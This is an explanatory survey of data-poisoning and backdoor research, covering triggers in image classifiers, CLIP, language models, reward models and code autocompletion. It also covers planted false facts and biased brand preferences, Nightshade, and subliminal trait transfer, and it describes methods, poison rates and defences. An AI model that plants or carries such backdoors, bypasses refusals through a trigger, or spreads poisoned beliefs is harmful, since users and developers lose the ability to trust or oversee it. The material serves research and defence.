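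In one backdoor attack on a handwritten-digit classifier, the trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern, placed in a corner that is always dark in the clean images. With the single pixel, the attack success rate was at least 99.9% for each of the 90 combinations of true digit and target digit, while the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Some of the filters in the network's first layer responded specifically to the trigger. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set.

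Gu and colleagues then attacked a detector for US traffic signs, using triggers the size of a sticky note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The poisoned models classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the unpoisoned model. But with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a developer who checked each class separately might have noticed. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and a poisoned model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

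The attacker in these experiments runs the training on the victim's behalf. Gu and colleagues planted the backdoors by poisoning the data, but for some digit attacks they also had to adjust the step size or batch size, which someone who only supplies data can't do. Later work showed that these adjustments are often unnecessary. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with a standard training procedure and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000, or 0.15%.

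Backdoor attacks can also target models that aren't neural networks. In 2026 Khan and Abusaqer stamped a small white square on images of digits and of clothing (the Fashion-MNIST dataset), relabelled them, and trained three older kinds of model on 8,000 images.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 20% poison | ASR, 5% poison | ASR, 10% poison | ASR, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
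| Digits, logistic regression | 90.1% | 89.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 82.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Digits, random forest | 94.8% | 94.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 83.0% | 82.0% | 96.7% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 76.7% | 73.4% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.6% | 84.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |

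Logistic regression on digits comes close to the simplified model above. It has a separate weight for every pixel, and the weights for a corner that is always dark in clean digits don't affect how those digits are classified, so training on poisoned images can set them freely. The random forest, which random label errors barely affected, was the easiest to backdoor. The lowest poisoning rate was still 400 images, so these results don't show how few would have been enough.

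### Faces and glasses

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who could only add training examples and knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. The attacker wanted a face-recognition system, trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, to mistake somebody else for a chosen person.

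In the simplest version, the attacker took one photograph of a face, made five copies with slight random noise, and labelled them with the chosen person's name. In all ten repetitions, the system then misidentified every new noisy copy of that photograph. This is closer to a targeted attack than to a backdoor, because it works only for variations of one picture.

To make it work for any face, Chen and colleagues pasted a picture of sunglasses onto photographs of various people. With 57 such images the ASR was about 90%. That is less than 0.01% of the dataset, but the average person in it had only about 470 photographs, so the poison would make up roughly a tenth of everything under that person's name. In another version they blended a faint pattern of random pixels into the whole image:

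x′ = αk + (1 − α)x,

where k is the pattern and α its strength. The attacker can use a low α for the poisoned images, which people might inspect, and a higher one at test time. With 115 poisoned images at a strength of 0.2, which is hard to notice, the ASR was 97% when the test images had a strength of 0.5.

Real glasses were less reliable triggers than digital ones. Five volunteers wore them in front of a camera at five angles, and the attacker added both edited images and photographs of the other four wearers to the training set. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 100% for two of the five people, but the rate for the other three stayed below 100% even with 200. Reading glasses worked less well. A physical object can therefore serve as a backdoor trigger, but less dependably than the near-perfect rates from edited images suggest.

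### Backdoors with correct labels

Anyone who checks a photograph of a frog labelled "bird" can see that the label is wrong. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues first tried pasting the patch only onto images that already belonged to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. But even when they patched a quarter of the images in the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

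The gradient in the simplified model explains the failure. A poisoned image raises w in proportion to 1 − p. If the image clearly shows a bird and is labelled "bird", p is already close to 1 without the patch. At p = 0.99, the image raises w only about a hundredth as much as a badly mislabelled image would. The model can classify the image by its ordinary content, so it learns little from the patch.

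Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the patch. One method used an image generator to move each picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, changed the pixels a little in the direction that most increased the loss of a separately trained model. People could still recognise what the images showed. With 75 of these images, the ASR exceeded 50% for half of the classes. To check their explanation, the researchers tracked the loss on the poisoned images during training. The loss was low with the patch and stayed high without it, so the model was relying on the patch to classify them.

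When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in the target class, the model depended on the patch so heavily that it could not recognise images of that class without it. Very blurred or noisy images also worked poorly as poison, probably because the model then learns to use the patch only when nothing else is visible, whereas at test time the patch has to override a clear picture of something else.

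The poison still contains the trigger in these attacks, so an inspector might spot it. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept it out of the training data altogether by adapting feature collision. Let s̃ be an image from the source class, the class the attacker wants the model to get wrong, with the patch added. The attacker starts from an ordinary image b of the target class and looks for a poisoned image z that minimises

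‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with no pixel more than 16 brightness levels away from b.

Here f gives the network's features. As in the original attack, training the last layer then moves the decision boundary, but now it moves past source images that carry the patch. To make the attack work on new images and with the patch in any position, Saha and colleagues kept drawing new source images and patch positions while they optimised the poison.

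The researchers added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class and trained the last layer of a network to separate two classes. Accuracy on source images with the patch fell to 43.7%, from 98.7% for an unpoisoned model, while clean accuracy was 98.2%. Ordinary mislabelled poison reduced accuracy on patched images to 42.4% in the same test, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack there. Hiding it weakened the attack more in harder settings. With 1,000 classes and 400 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 36%, and the attack became less effective when the victim retrained more layers.

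Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, found that both of these methods had an ASR of about 4% on CIFAR-10 when networks were trained from scratch. Their own attack uses gradient matching, the method from *Witches' Brew*, but the attacker imitates the average gradient for many source images that have both the patch and the wrong label, instead of the gradient for a single mislabelled target. The network thus learns to associate the patch with the wrong label across many images. The attacker also chooses to poison images that already produce large gradients, and repeatedly retrains the substitute network on the unfinished poison so that it behaves more like the victim's. Together, these two steps raised the ASR from 34% to 85% with 500 poisoned images. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, the ASR was 44%. Results varied widely between pairs of classes, from almost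 complete success to very little.

Developers increasingly add generated images to their training sets, which gives attackers another place to put a trigger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a clean-label attack that adds the trigger to the internal representation the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to produce a picture, rather than to the pixels.

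### Captions instead of labels

Models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of pictures and captions gathered from the web, without the human labellers who might notice a strange image in a hand-labelled dataset. CLIP has an image network and a text network, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training brings the embeddings of a matching picture and caption closer together and moves mismatched ones apart. To classify a new picture, the user compares its embedding with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

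In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) put a small patch on various images and paired them with captions about the target class. Captions, unlike fixed labels, have embeddings that can change during training. Training can therefore bring a patched image and its caption together by moving the image's embedding, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's. Using many different captions makes the image's embedding more likely to move, because it is easier to change how the network represents one patch than how it represents hundreds of sentences.

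With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million (0.01%), the attack had an ASR of about 50% in a test with 1,000 possible classes. The patch covered about half a percent of the picture. Clean accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The embeddings of two unrelated pictures normally had a similarity of about 0.1 (the maximum is 1), but adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78. A targeted attack needed only three copies of one picture with false captions to make the model misclassify that picture 40% of the time.

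A false caption may still look odd to a human. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a clean-label version in which the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures whose captions already mention the target.

### Backdoors in language models

In text, the trigger can be a word or phrase instead of a patch. An attacker who wants a review classifier to rate text about a certain film as positive can add negative sentences containing the film's title to the training data and label them positive. But a developer who notices that the classifier mishandles the title can search the training data for it and delete the poisoned examples.

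*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that the poisoned examples needn't mention the trigger. Like MetaPoison, the attack simulates training, here for a single step, and calculates how the attacker's loss on sentences containing the trigger depends on each word of the poisoned examples. Words can't be changed gradually as pixels can, so the algorithm uses the gradient to estimate which substitute word would lower this loss most, makes that substitution, and repeats until none of the trigger's words remain. As in MetaPoison, the gradients are averaged over several models.

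They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on about 67,000 film-review sentences and tested it on 100 negative sentences containing the trigger. With 50 poisoned examples that named the film, the model rated all 100 test sentences as positive. With 50 concealed examples, it rated 49 of the 100 as positive. Accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8%. The concealed examples were often ungrammatical, so a reader might become suspicious even though a search for the title would find nothing.

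The attack also worked on generated text, though less well. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negatively about a smartphone brand. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of its continuations were negative. Some of those examples criticised other technology products instead. A language model represents related names in similar ways, so training it on text about one may well affect what it generates about another. This would help to explain why concealment is possible.

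Those models each performed one task. Instruction tuning, an early part of post-training, teaches a model to follow written instructions across many tasks, and the data may include examples from users. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether poison in some tasks would affect others. The triggers were ordinary phrases, such as a politician's name. The researchers selected poisoned examples with a simple approximation that treats a text as an unordered collection of words. About 100 poisoned examples were enough to make the model treat a trigger as negative, or produce useless output when it appeared, across many tasks that weren't in the training data. An attacker therefore doesn't have to foresee what users will ask the model to do with a text that contains the trigger. The larger models they tested were more vulnerable.

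Preference data is harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the harmful answer as the better one, so that the model refuses dangerous requests unless the trigger is present. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmless answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The backdoor carried over to the language model only at poison rates of about 5%.

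The gap arises because the poison has to pass through two rounds of training. The annotator can corrupt the reward model directly, but the language model generates the answers used in the second round. If the language model rarely produces harmful answers to prompts with the trigger, the corrupted reward model has few chances to reward them. An attack can therefore succeed on the reward model but produce a much weaker backdoor in the finished assistant.

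### How precisely a model learns its trigger

An attacker usually wants the backdoor to work every time the trigger appears and never otherwise. The image experiments suggest that models can tell the trigger from other patterns fairly well. When Chen and colleagues replaced the trigger with different glasses or a different pattern, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0%. This doesn't mean that the model had learned the exact trigger, because its response also depended on the trigger's strength. With the random-pixel pattern, the ASR fell from 97% at a strength of 0.5 to 54% at 0.2 and 2% at 0.1. Carlini and Terzis found that position can matter too. A model trained on 75 images with the patch in one corner responded less when the patch was elsewhere. With more than about 300 poisoned images, placing the patch at random positions worked better for the attacker, and the model then responded to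 it wherever it was.

Testing a few wrong triggers also reveals little about what a determined search would find. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) describes a way to make working alternative triggers without access to the original trigger or the training data. The method generates altered images that fool the model, and a person then picks out colours or cropped pieces from them to use as new triggers. So people other than the attacker may be able to use a backdoor even if it is rarely triggered by accident.

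A rare string of characters is the easiest trigger for a language model to learn precisely, because almost nothing else resembles it. Ordinary users will also almost never type it, but it looks strange in the training data and in the prompt.

An ordinary phrase, like the film title or the politician's name, looks normal in both places, but anyone who uses it can trigger the backdoor by accident. If one request in 2,000 mentions the politician, a chatbot that handles a million requests a day will show the target behaviour up to 500 times a day. This helps an attacker who wants to influence what the public reads, but for one who wants secret access, each occurrence risks revealing the backdoor.

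A trigger can also be a meaning or a circumstance. In *Sleeper Agents* (unrelated to the image attack with almost the same name), Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave differently depending on the year given in the prompt. Such a trigger has no fixed wording, so the model has to recognise it in forms that were absent from training, and it may react to a quoted date as though it were today's date.

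Style is an even vaguer trigger because formality and old-fashioned grammar come in degrees, with no sharp line between texts that have the trigger and texts that don't. If a model wrongly detected the style in 0.1% of ordinary requests, a chatbot handling a million such requests a day would misfire 1,000 times a day. The near-trigger accuracy that Souly and colleagues measured is a useful check, but only if the tester knows the trigger well enough to write near misses.

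### Backdoor or natural feature

It is harder to say what makes a trigger a backdoor when the trigger is less artificial. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a planted trigger can't be distinguished from a feature that was already in the dataset.

They support this with two kinds of example. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Every poisoned picture was a plausible photograph of a cat in a hat, but the trained model tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. The second kind involves features that work just like triggers although nobody planted them. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes a model trained on the ordinary ImageNet data more likely to predict "tennis ball", and earlier work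 found that adding antlers has a similar effect with "deer" in CIFAR-10.

An attacker could paste hats onto the cats in a hundred photographs, or a hundred owners could put hats on their cats and upload the photographs. If the resulting files are identical, an algorithm given only the files must flag both sets or neither, so it will be wrong about one of them, however much computing power it has. Methods that find backdoors must therefore rely on an extra assumption, such as that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's features or that the trigger is small.

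Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any function φ that gives 1 or 0 for an input, such as "has a red square". Let g(k) be how well a model does, on average, on an example with the feature when exactly k other training examples have it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more such example. To estimate it for a red square on 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

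They justify the assumption by pointing out that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's trigger. But useful features can be strong too. They say that one more picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, so a filter that removes the strongest features could delete the few examples from which the model learns an uncommon but legitimate class.

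The argument is sound, but it applies to a detector that has only the dataset. Developers often also know who supplied each file and when, so they could distinguish a hundred cats in hats from one new account from a hundred supplied by unconnected owners. The argument also doesn't make every backdoor hard to find. A bright square on mislabelled frogs, for example, violates assumptions that are reasonable for almost any photograph collection. For some purposes the attacker's intention doesn't matter, since a security camera that takes every person in a hat for a cat needs repair whether or not someone planted the error.

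## False beliefs and biased preferences planted without a trigger

An attacker who wants the public to distrust a vaccine or prefer one make of car can add many false or biased statements about the subject to the training data, so that the trained model repeats them to anyone who asks about it. A backdoor does not suit this purpose because it does nothing until its trigger appears.

### How repetition shifts a preference

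Suppose the training data compare two car makers, A and B, in sentences that are identical up to the point where they name the more reliable one. Of these sentences, a name A and b name B. If the model gives A the probability p and B the probability 1 − p, its total loss on these sentences is

−a log p − b log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = a/(a + b). Training therefore pulls the model's probability towards the share of statements that name A.

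With 60 sentences for A and 40 for B, p is 60%. An attacker who adds 100 sentences naming B lowers p to 60/200, or 30%, and the model now prefers B. If the clean data contained 6,000 sentences for A and 4,000 for B, the same 100 sentences would lower p only to 59.4%. As with other narrow targets, a subject's protection depends on the amount of clean text about that particular question.

A real network uses the same parameters for many related sentences instead of keeping a separate count for each, so training on praise for B's comfort may also raise the probability of a claim that B is reliable.

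### Measuring a preference between two names

Asking a model which company it prefers gives a crude measurement, because the answer may stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. Researchers therefore often compare how likely the model finds two ready-made texts. The log-likelihood of a text y after a prompt x is the sum over its tokens:

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

This example compares the sentences "Arlo outlasts Bexa" and "Bexa outlasts Arlo", which name two invented makers, and treats each word as one token. Before poisoning, the model gives the three words of the first sentence probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.40, so its log-likelihood is −1.20 − 2.30 − 0.92 = −4.42. The second sentence has probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.50 and a log-likelihood of −4.61. The first is higher by 0.18, so the model prefers Arlo. After poisoning in favour of Bexa, the first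 sentence has probabilities of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.40 (log-likelihood −4.61), and the second has 0.25, 0.12 and 0.50 (−4.20). The second is now higher by 0.41, which makes it 1.5 times as likely as the first.

Both sentences contain the same words, so length favors neither. A tester usually records only which sentence wins and repeats the comparison with many pairs, so a score of 50% means no overall preference. This method ignores the size of the lead, so a drop from 0.18 to 0.01 counts as no change.

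In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used this measure to test whether text written like web comments could bias a model. They chose three pairs of competitors: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote short questions with answers that favoured one company for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 of these texts as poison and kept 20 for testing. Then they pretrained models of five sizes on web text, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The table gives the share of test comparisons in which each model preferred the favoured company, averaged over the three pairs. The figures in brackets give the change from an unpoisoned model of the same size.

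| Parameters | No poison | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% (+3.0) | 64.8% (+9.5) | 73.9% (+18.6) |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 57.9% (+4.7) | 69.2% (+16.0) | 73.3% (+20.1) |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% (+6.5) | 68.4% (+15.1) | 73.0% (+19.6) |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 63.2% (+11.1) | 69.8% (+17.6) | 72.9% (+20.7) |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% (+11.2) | 71.2% (+18.7) | 71.5% (+19.0) |

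At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, larger models seem more vulnerable, but they also trained on more poison. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at this rate the smallest trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest on about 520,000. Comparing models with similar amounts of poison removes most of the difference. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on 260,000 to 285,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points.

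The shift levels off at about 20 points, so even the most heavily poisoned models preferred the other company in more than a quarter of comparisons. With only 20 test texts per pair of companies, the 3-point shift in the smallest model could be noise, but the shifts of 15 points or more are too large and regular to be noise.

Most of the results come from poison formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily find. Graf and colleagues repeated the test at the 0.1% rate with plain question-and-answer labels and with no labels at all, and the shifts were almost as large, between 17.4 and 19.6 points. But they tested each model in the same format as its poison, so the results don't show how well a bias learned in one format carries over to another. A higher likelihood for a ready-made sentence also doesn't prove that a chatbot would volunteer the same opinion.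 The shift became much smaller after the models were fine-tuned into assistants.

### False facts

A model's preferences between car makers are weak to begin with, but an established fact should be harder to change because the model has already learned it from many sources. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested this in *Layer of Truth* using continued pretraining, in which a developer updates a finished model by training it on newly collected text. They took 52 facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal on land, and paired each with a plausible false version (that the tiger is). They wrote up both versions in the style of news reports, encyclopaedias, forums, academic papers and social media, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these texts.

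The training text contained only statements about these facts, so the poison rate was the share of those statements that were false. The models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions when 10% of the statements were false, to 27–33% at 50%, and to more than 55% at 90% and 100%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which doesn't match its detailed results.) About a quarter to a third of answers matched neither the true nor the false answer, and this share changed little as the poison rate rose, so the models were replacing true answers with false ones rather than making more errors of other kinds.

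These rates resemble the outcome of a majority vote. When nine statements in ten give the true version, it is by far the more common answer. When the statements are split evenly, the two versions are about equally common among the answers that match either. The model's original pretraining gave the true version surprisingly little extra protection. But few real updates would consist entirely of statements about 52 facts, and ordinary text might well dilute the effect.

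A model's preferences stayed stable for a long time and then flipped within a short stretch of training. When trained only on false statements, a model shifted visibly after about 1,000 steps. The paper equates this to about 100,000 tokens, although its settings allow up to 1,024 tokens a step, or about a million in total. Churina and colleagues suggest that false associations build up unseen until they reach a threshold. The measure may account for part of the abruptness, though. If the true answer's lead in log-likelihood shrinks steadily from 5 to −5, a test that records only which answer is more likely shows no change until the lead reaches zero, and then a sudden flip.

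To find where in the network the change happens, they used the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and only the last one is meant to produce a prediction. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, as if processing had stopped there, and compares the scores of the true and false answers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the false answer overtook the true one mainly from layer 25 onwards. At the last layer, the false answer scored an average of 7.3 higher than the true one after training on false statements only, compared with 1.5 higher when half of the statements were false. In the cheetah example, the poisoned model still gave the cheetah a higher score through the first 24 layers, and the tiger overtook it at about layer 28.

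Churina and colleagues also copied the internal state of an unpoisoned model into a poisoned one, one layer at a time. This restored up to 56.8% of the lost answers and worked best near the end of the network. They conclude that poisoning mainly disrupts the late stage that determines the model's answer. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a late layer's state already contains most of the finished answer, so one would expect copying it to restore the answer.

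Models poisoned for a short time defended the false facts as well as repeating them, explaining for example that helium has the atomic number 4 because it has four protons. When asked in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers than before, but unclear answers were more common than the planted ones. After longer training, the explanations broke down into repetition. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell much further than those of models trained for equally long on unpoisoned text. A developer would probably notice damage on this scale.

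Much smaller amounts of poison are harder to notice and could still do harm in medicine. In *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University reported an attack on the Pile, a widely used training dataset. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US government's health-research agency, says that even a small amount of medical misinformation produced harmful models. According to TechSpot, the researchers had a language model write convincing misinformation about 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medication. In one experiment they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot also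 reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this rate, but that figure means little without the error rate of an unpoisoned model, which the article doesn't give.

The poisoned models did about as well as the control models on all five medical benchmarks. This can happen when few questions cover the targeted subject. If 10 of 1,000 exam questions concern vaccines and the poison makes the model miss three more of them, its score falls by only 0.3 percentage points. Benchmarks also test whether a model can pick the right answer to an exam question, while patients ask open questions, to which a model may add unprompted false claims. The errors that the benchmarks missed extended beyond the targeted subjects, since the more heavily poisoned models also produced more harmful content on other medical subjects. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications,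 Part II* concludes that benchmark scores can't serve as a primary safety signal. It adds that for medical tools that look up documents, instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead. Their program picks out medical terms and the claims that connect them, then looks for those connections in a knowledge graph, a database of verified relations such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, according to NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution. However, it may also flag a true statement as false if the graph doesn't include it. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate whether an attacker could corrupt such graphs by adding machine-written papers to the medical literature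 that researchers use to build them.

### Slanted answers and insecure code

Post-training data give an attacker more leverage because they are far smaller and show the model directly how to answer. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model behave as if every question on a subject ended with a secret instruction, such as to describe a politician negatively. They collected questions about the subject, had a stronger model answer them with the instruction attached, and then removed the instruction. This left ordinary questions paired with slanted answers for the model to learn from. They call this a backdoor but note that it isn't strictly one, since the "trigger" is the subject of the user's question.

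The attack targeted Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter assistant fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. Poisoning 520 of these (1%) raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 44.5%, about OpenAI from 6% to 72%, and about abortion from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion was the hardest subject because the pretraining data contain so much long-running debate about it, whereas OpenAI is a fairly recent subject. This fits the counting argument above, though three subjects are too few to confirm it.

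Just 52 poisoned examples made 40% of the model's answers about Biden negative, and 26 examples made 26% negative. Using more than 520 didn't raise that share further, probably because some questions, such as whose vice president he was, leave no room for an opinion. The poisoning didn't lower the quality of answers to general questions. The quality of answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 on a ten-point scale, but only someone who tested that subject would notice.

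This drop in quality also helps defenders. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training example and discarded those with low ratings, which removed most of the poison in most settings. This filtering worked less well for abortion and for positive bias towards Biden, where a slanted answer can still be a good one. Telling the trained model to avoid bias had almost no effect.

In programming, the planted preference can be for an insecure option. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked models that suggest how to continue a line of code. One attack promoted ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption and reveal patterns in the data. The researchers took code from 2,800 public projects and added 800 files that used ECB, along with similar sets of files for an outdated security protocol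 and for weak password protection. A model based on GPT-2 never suggested ECB first before the attack and always did afterwards. The outdated protocol went from 2.2% to 90.5% of first suggestions, and the weak password setting from 0.6% to 77.4%. Accuracy on other suggestions didn't change. After the attack, a second model, Pythia, built on an older type of network, never suggested ECB first but recommended the outdated protocol in 39.5% of cases.

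Schuster and colleagues also tried to restrict the attack to one project by linking the insecure choice to text typical of its files, such as the name of a module. This worked only partly, as GPT-2 put ECB first in 49.5% of tests in the targeted projects but also in 22% of tests elsewhere. The defences of the time did poorly. Two methods that look for unusual internal representations wrongly flagged 18% to 90% of clean files. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network and trains the rest further, got rid of the ECB suggestions in GPT-2 but lowered its overall accuracy from 92.6% to 90.5%, and Pythia's by about seven points.

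*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeScan, a newer kind of scanner that tests the finished model without access to its training data. CodeScan gives the model many harmless programming tasks, adds one candidate token at a time, and looks for code that recurs across tasks. Because the same flaw can appear with different variable names, it compares the structure of the code rather than its exact wording. A language model then judges whether the recurring structure is insecure. In tests on 117 models, including some poisoned without a trigger, CodeScan distinguished poisoned models from clean ones more than 97% of the time. But the user has to specify in advance which kind of vulnerability to look for, and the tests covered only three kinds.

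### Pictures of the wrong thing

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, so a planted misassociation connects a word with the wrong kind of picture. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) made models draw cats when asked for dogs. The researchers first examined how much clean data an attacker has to overcome. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned pictures, the word "dog" applies to about 0.1% of the pictures, and more than 92% of nouns apply to less than 0.04% each. An attacker targeting one word therefore has to overcome only a small fraction of the clean data.

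In a simple version of the attack, Shan and colleagues paired captions about dogs with pictures of cats. They trained a model from scratch on a million pairs, in which each concept had on average 2,260 clean examples, counting closely related words. Adding 500 mislabelled pairs gave an attack success rate of 82% as judged by people, and adding 1,000 gave 98%. The 500 pairs had this effect even though clean examples outnumbered them by more than four to one. Shan and colleagues' explanation is that the clean pictures show dogs in many settings and styles, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, while the poisoned pictures all push the model in the same direction.

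Nightshade strengthens this effect and hides the mismatch. It uses an existing image generator to make typical pictures of a cat, then uses a form of feature collision to alter real photographs of dogs so that they match the cat pictures in feature space. The altered photographs and their captions still look right to a human. About 50 such photographs gave a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 gave more than 84%, compared with an error rate below 8% for unpoisoned models. The number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the amount of clean data about the concept. The effect spread to related words, so poison aimed at "fantasy art" also changed pictures of dragons.

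The attack worked on large models, including Stable Diffusion XL, that had already been trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures of each concept. But in those tests the developer updated the model with only 100,000 new pictures, so 100 poisoned ones made up 0.1% of the update. A larger update would presumably contain more clean pictures of the concept and require more poisoned ones.

Shan and colleagues intended Nightshade to help artists deter companies from training on their work without permission. Developers can now counter it with LightShed, a system that learns to detect such alterations and remove them from pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed as suppressing a picture's content and amplifying the patterns that tools like Nightshade leave behind. The poison may be easier to recognise because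 of the same consistency that makes it strong.

### Attack or ordinary skew

Unpoisoned models have biases too. Before any attack, Alpaca gave positive answers to 82.5% of questions about Joe Biden, and GPT-2 already had ECB among its top five suggestions in every test because real programmers use it. A thousand reviews by satisfied customers may look the same as a thousand by one attacker, but the second set is an attack because one party wrote the reviews to change the model.

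The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers can compare the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one. However, extra text about a subject could change a model's opinion even if the text were neutral, so Yan, Yadav and colleagues trained another model on the same additional questions with unslanted answers. That model gave negative answers about Biden 0.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the poisoned model, so the slant caused the change. Attaching slanted answers to randomly chosen questions produced only 10.5%, and the poisoned model's opinions of comparable subjects hardly changed. Graf and colleagues had no control for neutral text about the companies, but this matters less because they swapped the names, and greater familiarity with both companies shouldn't favour either one.

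An outside auditor has no unpoisoned copy of the model for comparison. A score of 72% in favour of Citroen over Renault could come from an attack, from enthusiastic owners or from better cars. The auditor could compare the model with an earlier version, but a safety scandal at Renault would also cause a sudden shift. A developer can check false facts and insecure code against an outside standard, but no such standard exists for a preference between two car makers, so the auditor has to find out who wrote the training text.

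## Behaviour learned from examples that do not show it

A model can acquire a trait or a trigger that no single training example contains, because training picks up patterns that run across thousands of examples. People reading through the data can find a frog labelled "bird" or a false claim about a vaccine, but they don't notice these patterns. This can happen by accident. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset of business skills that made Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. An attacker could try to cause such side effects on purpose.

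### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. This worked reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. It also worked when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. It worked for only a few animals with the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

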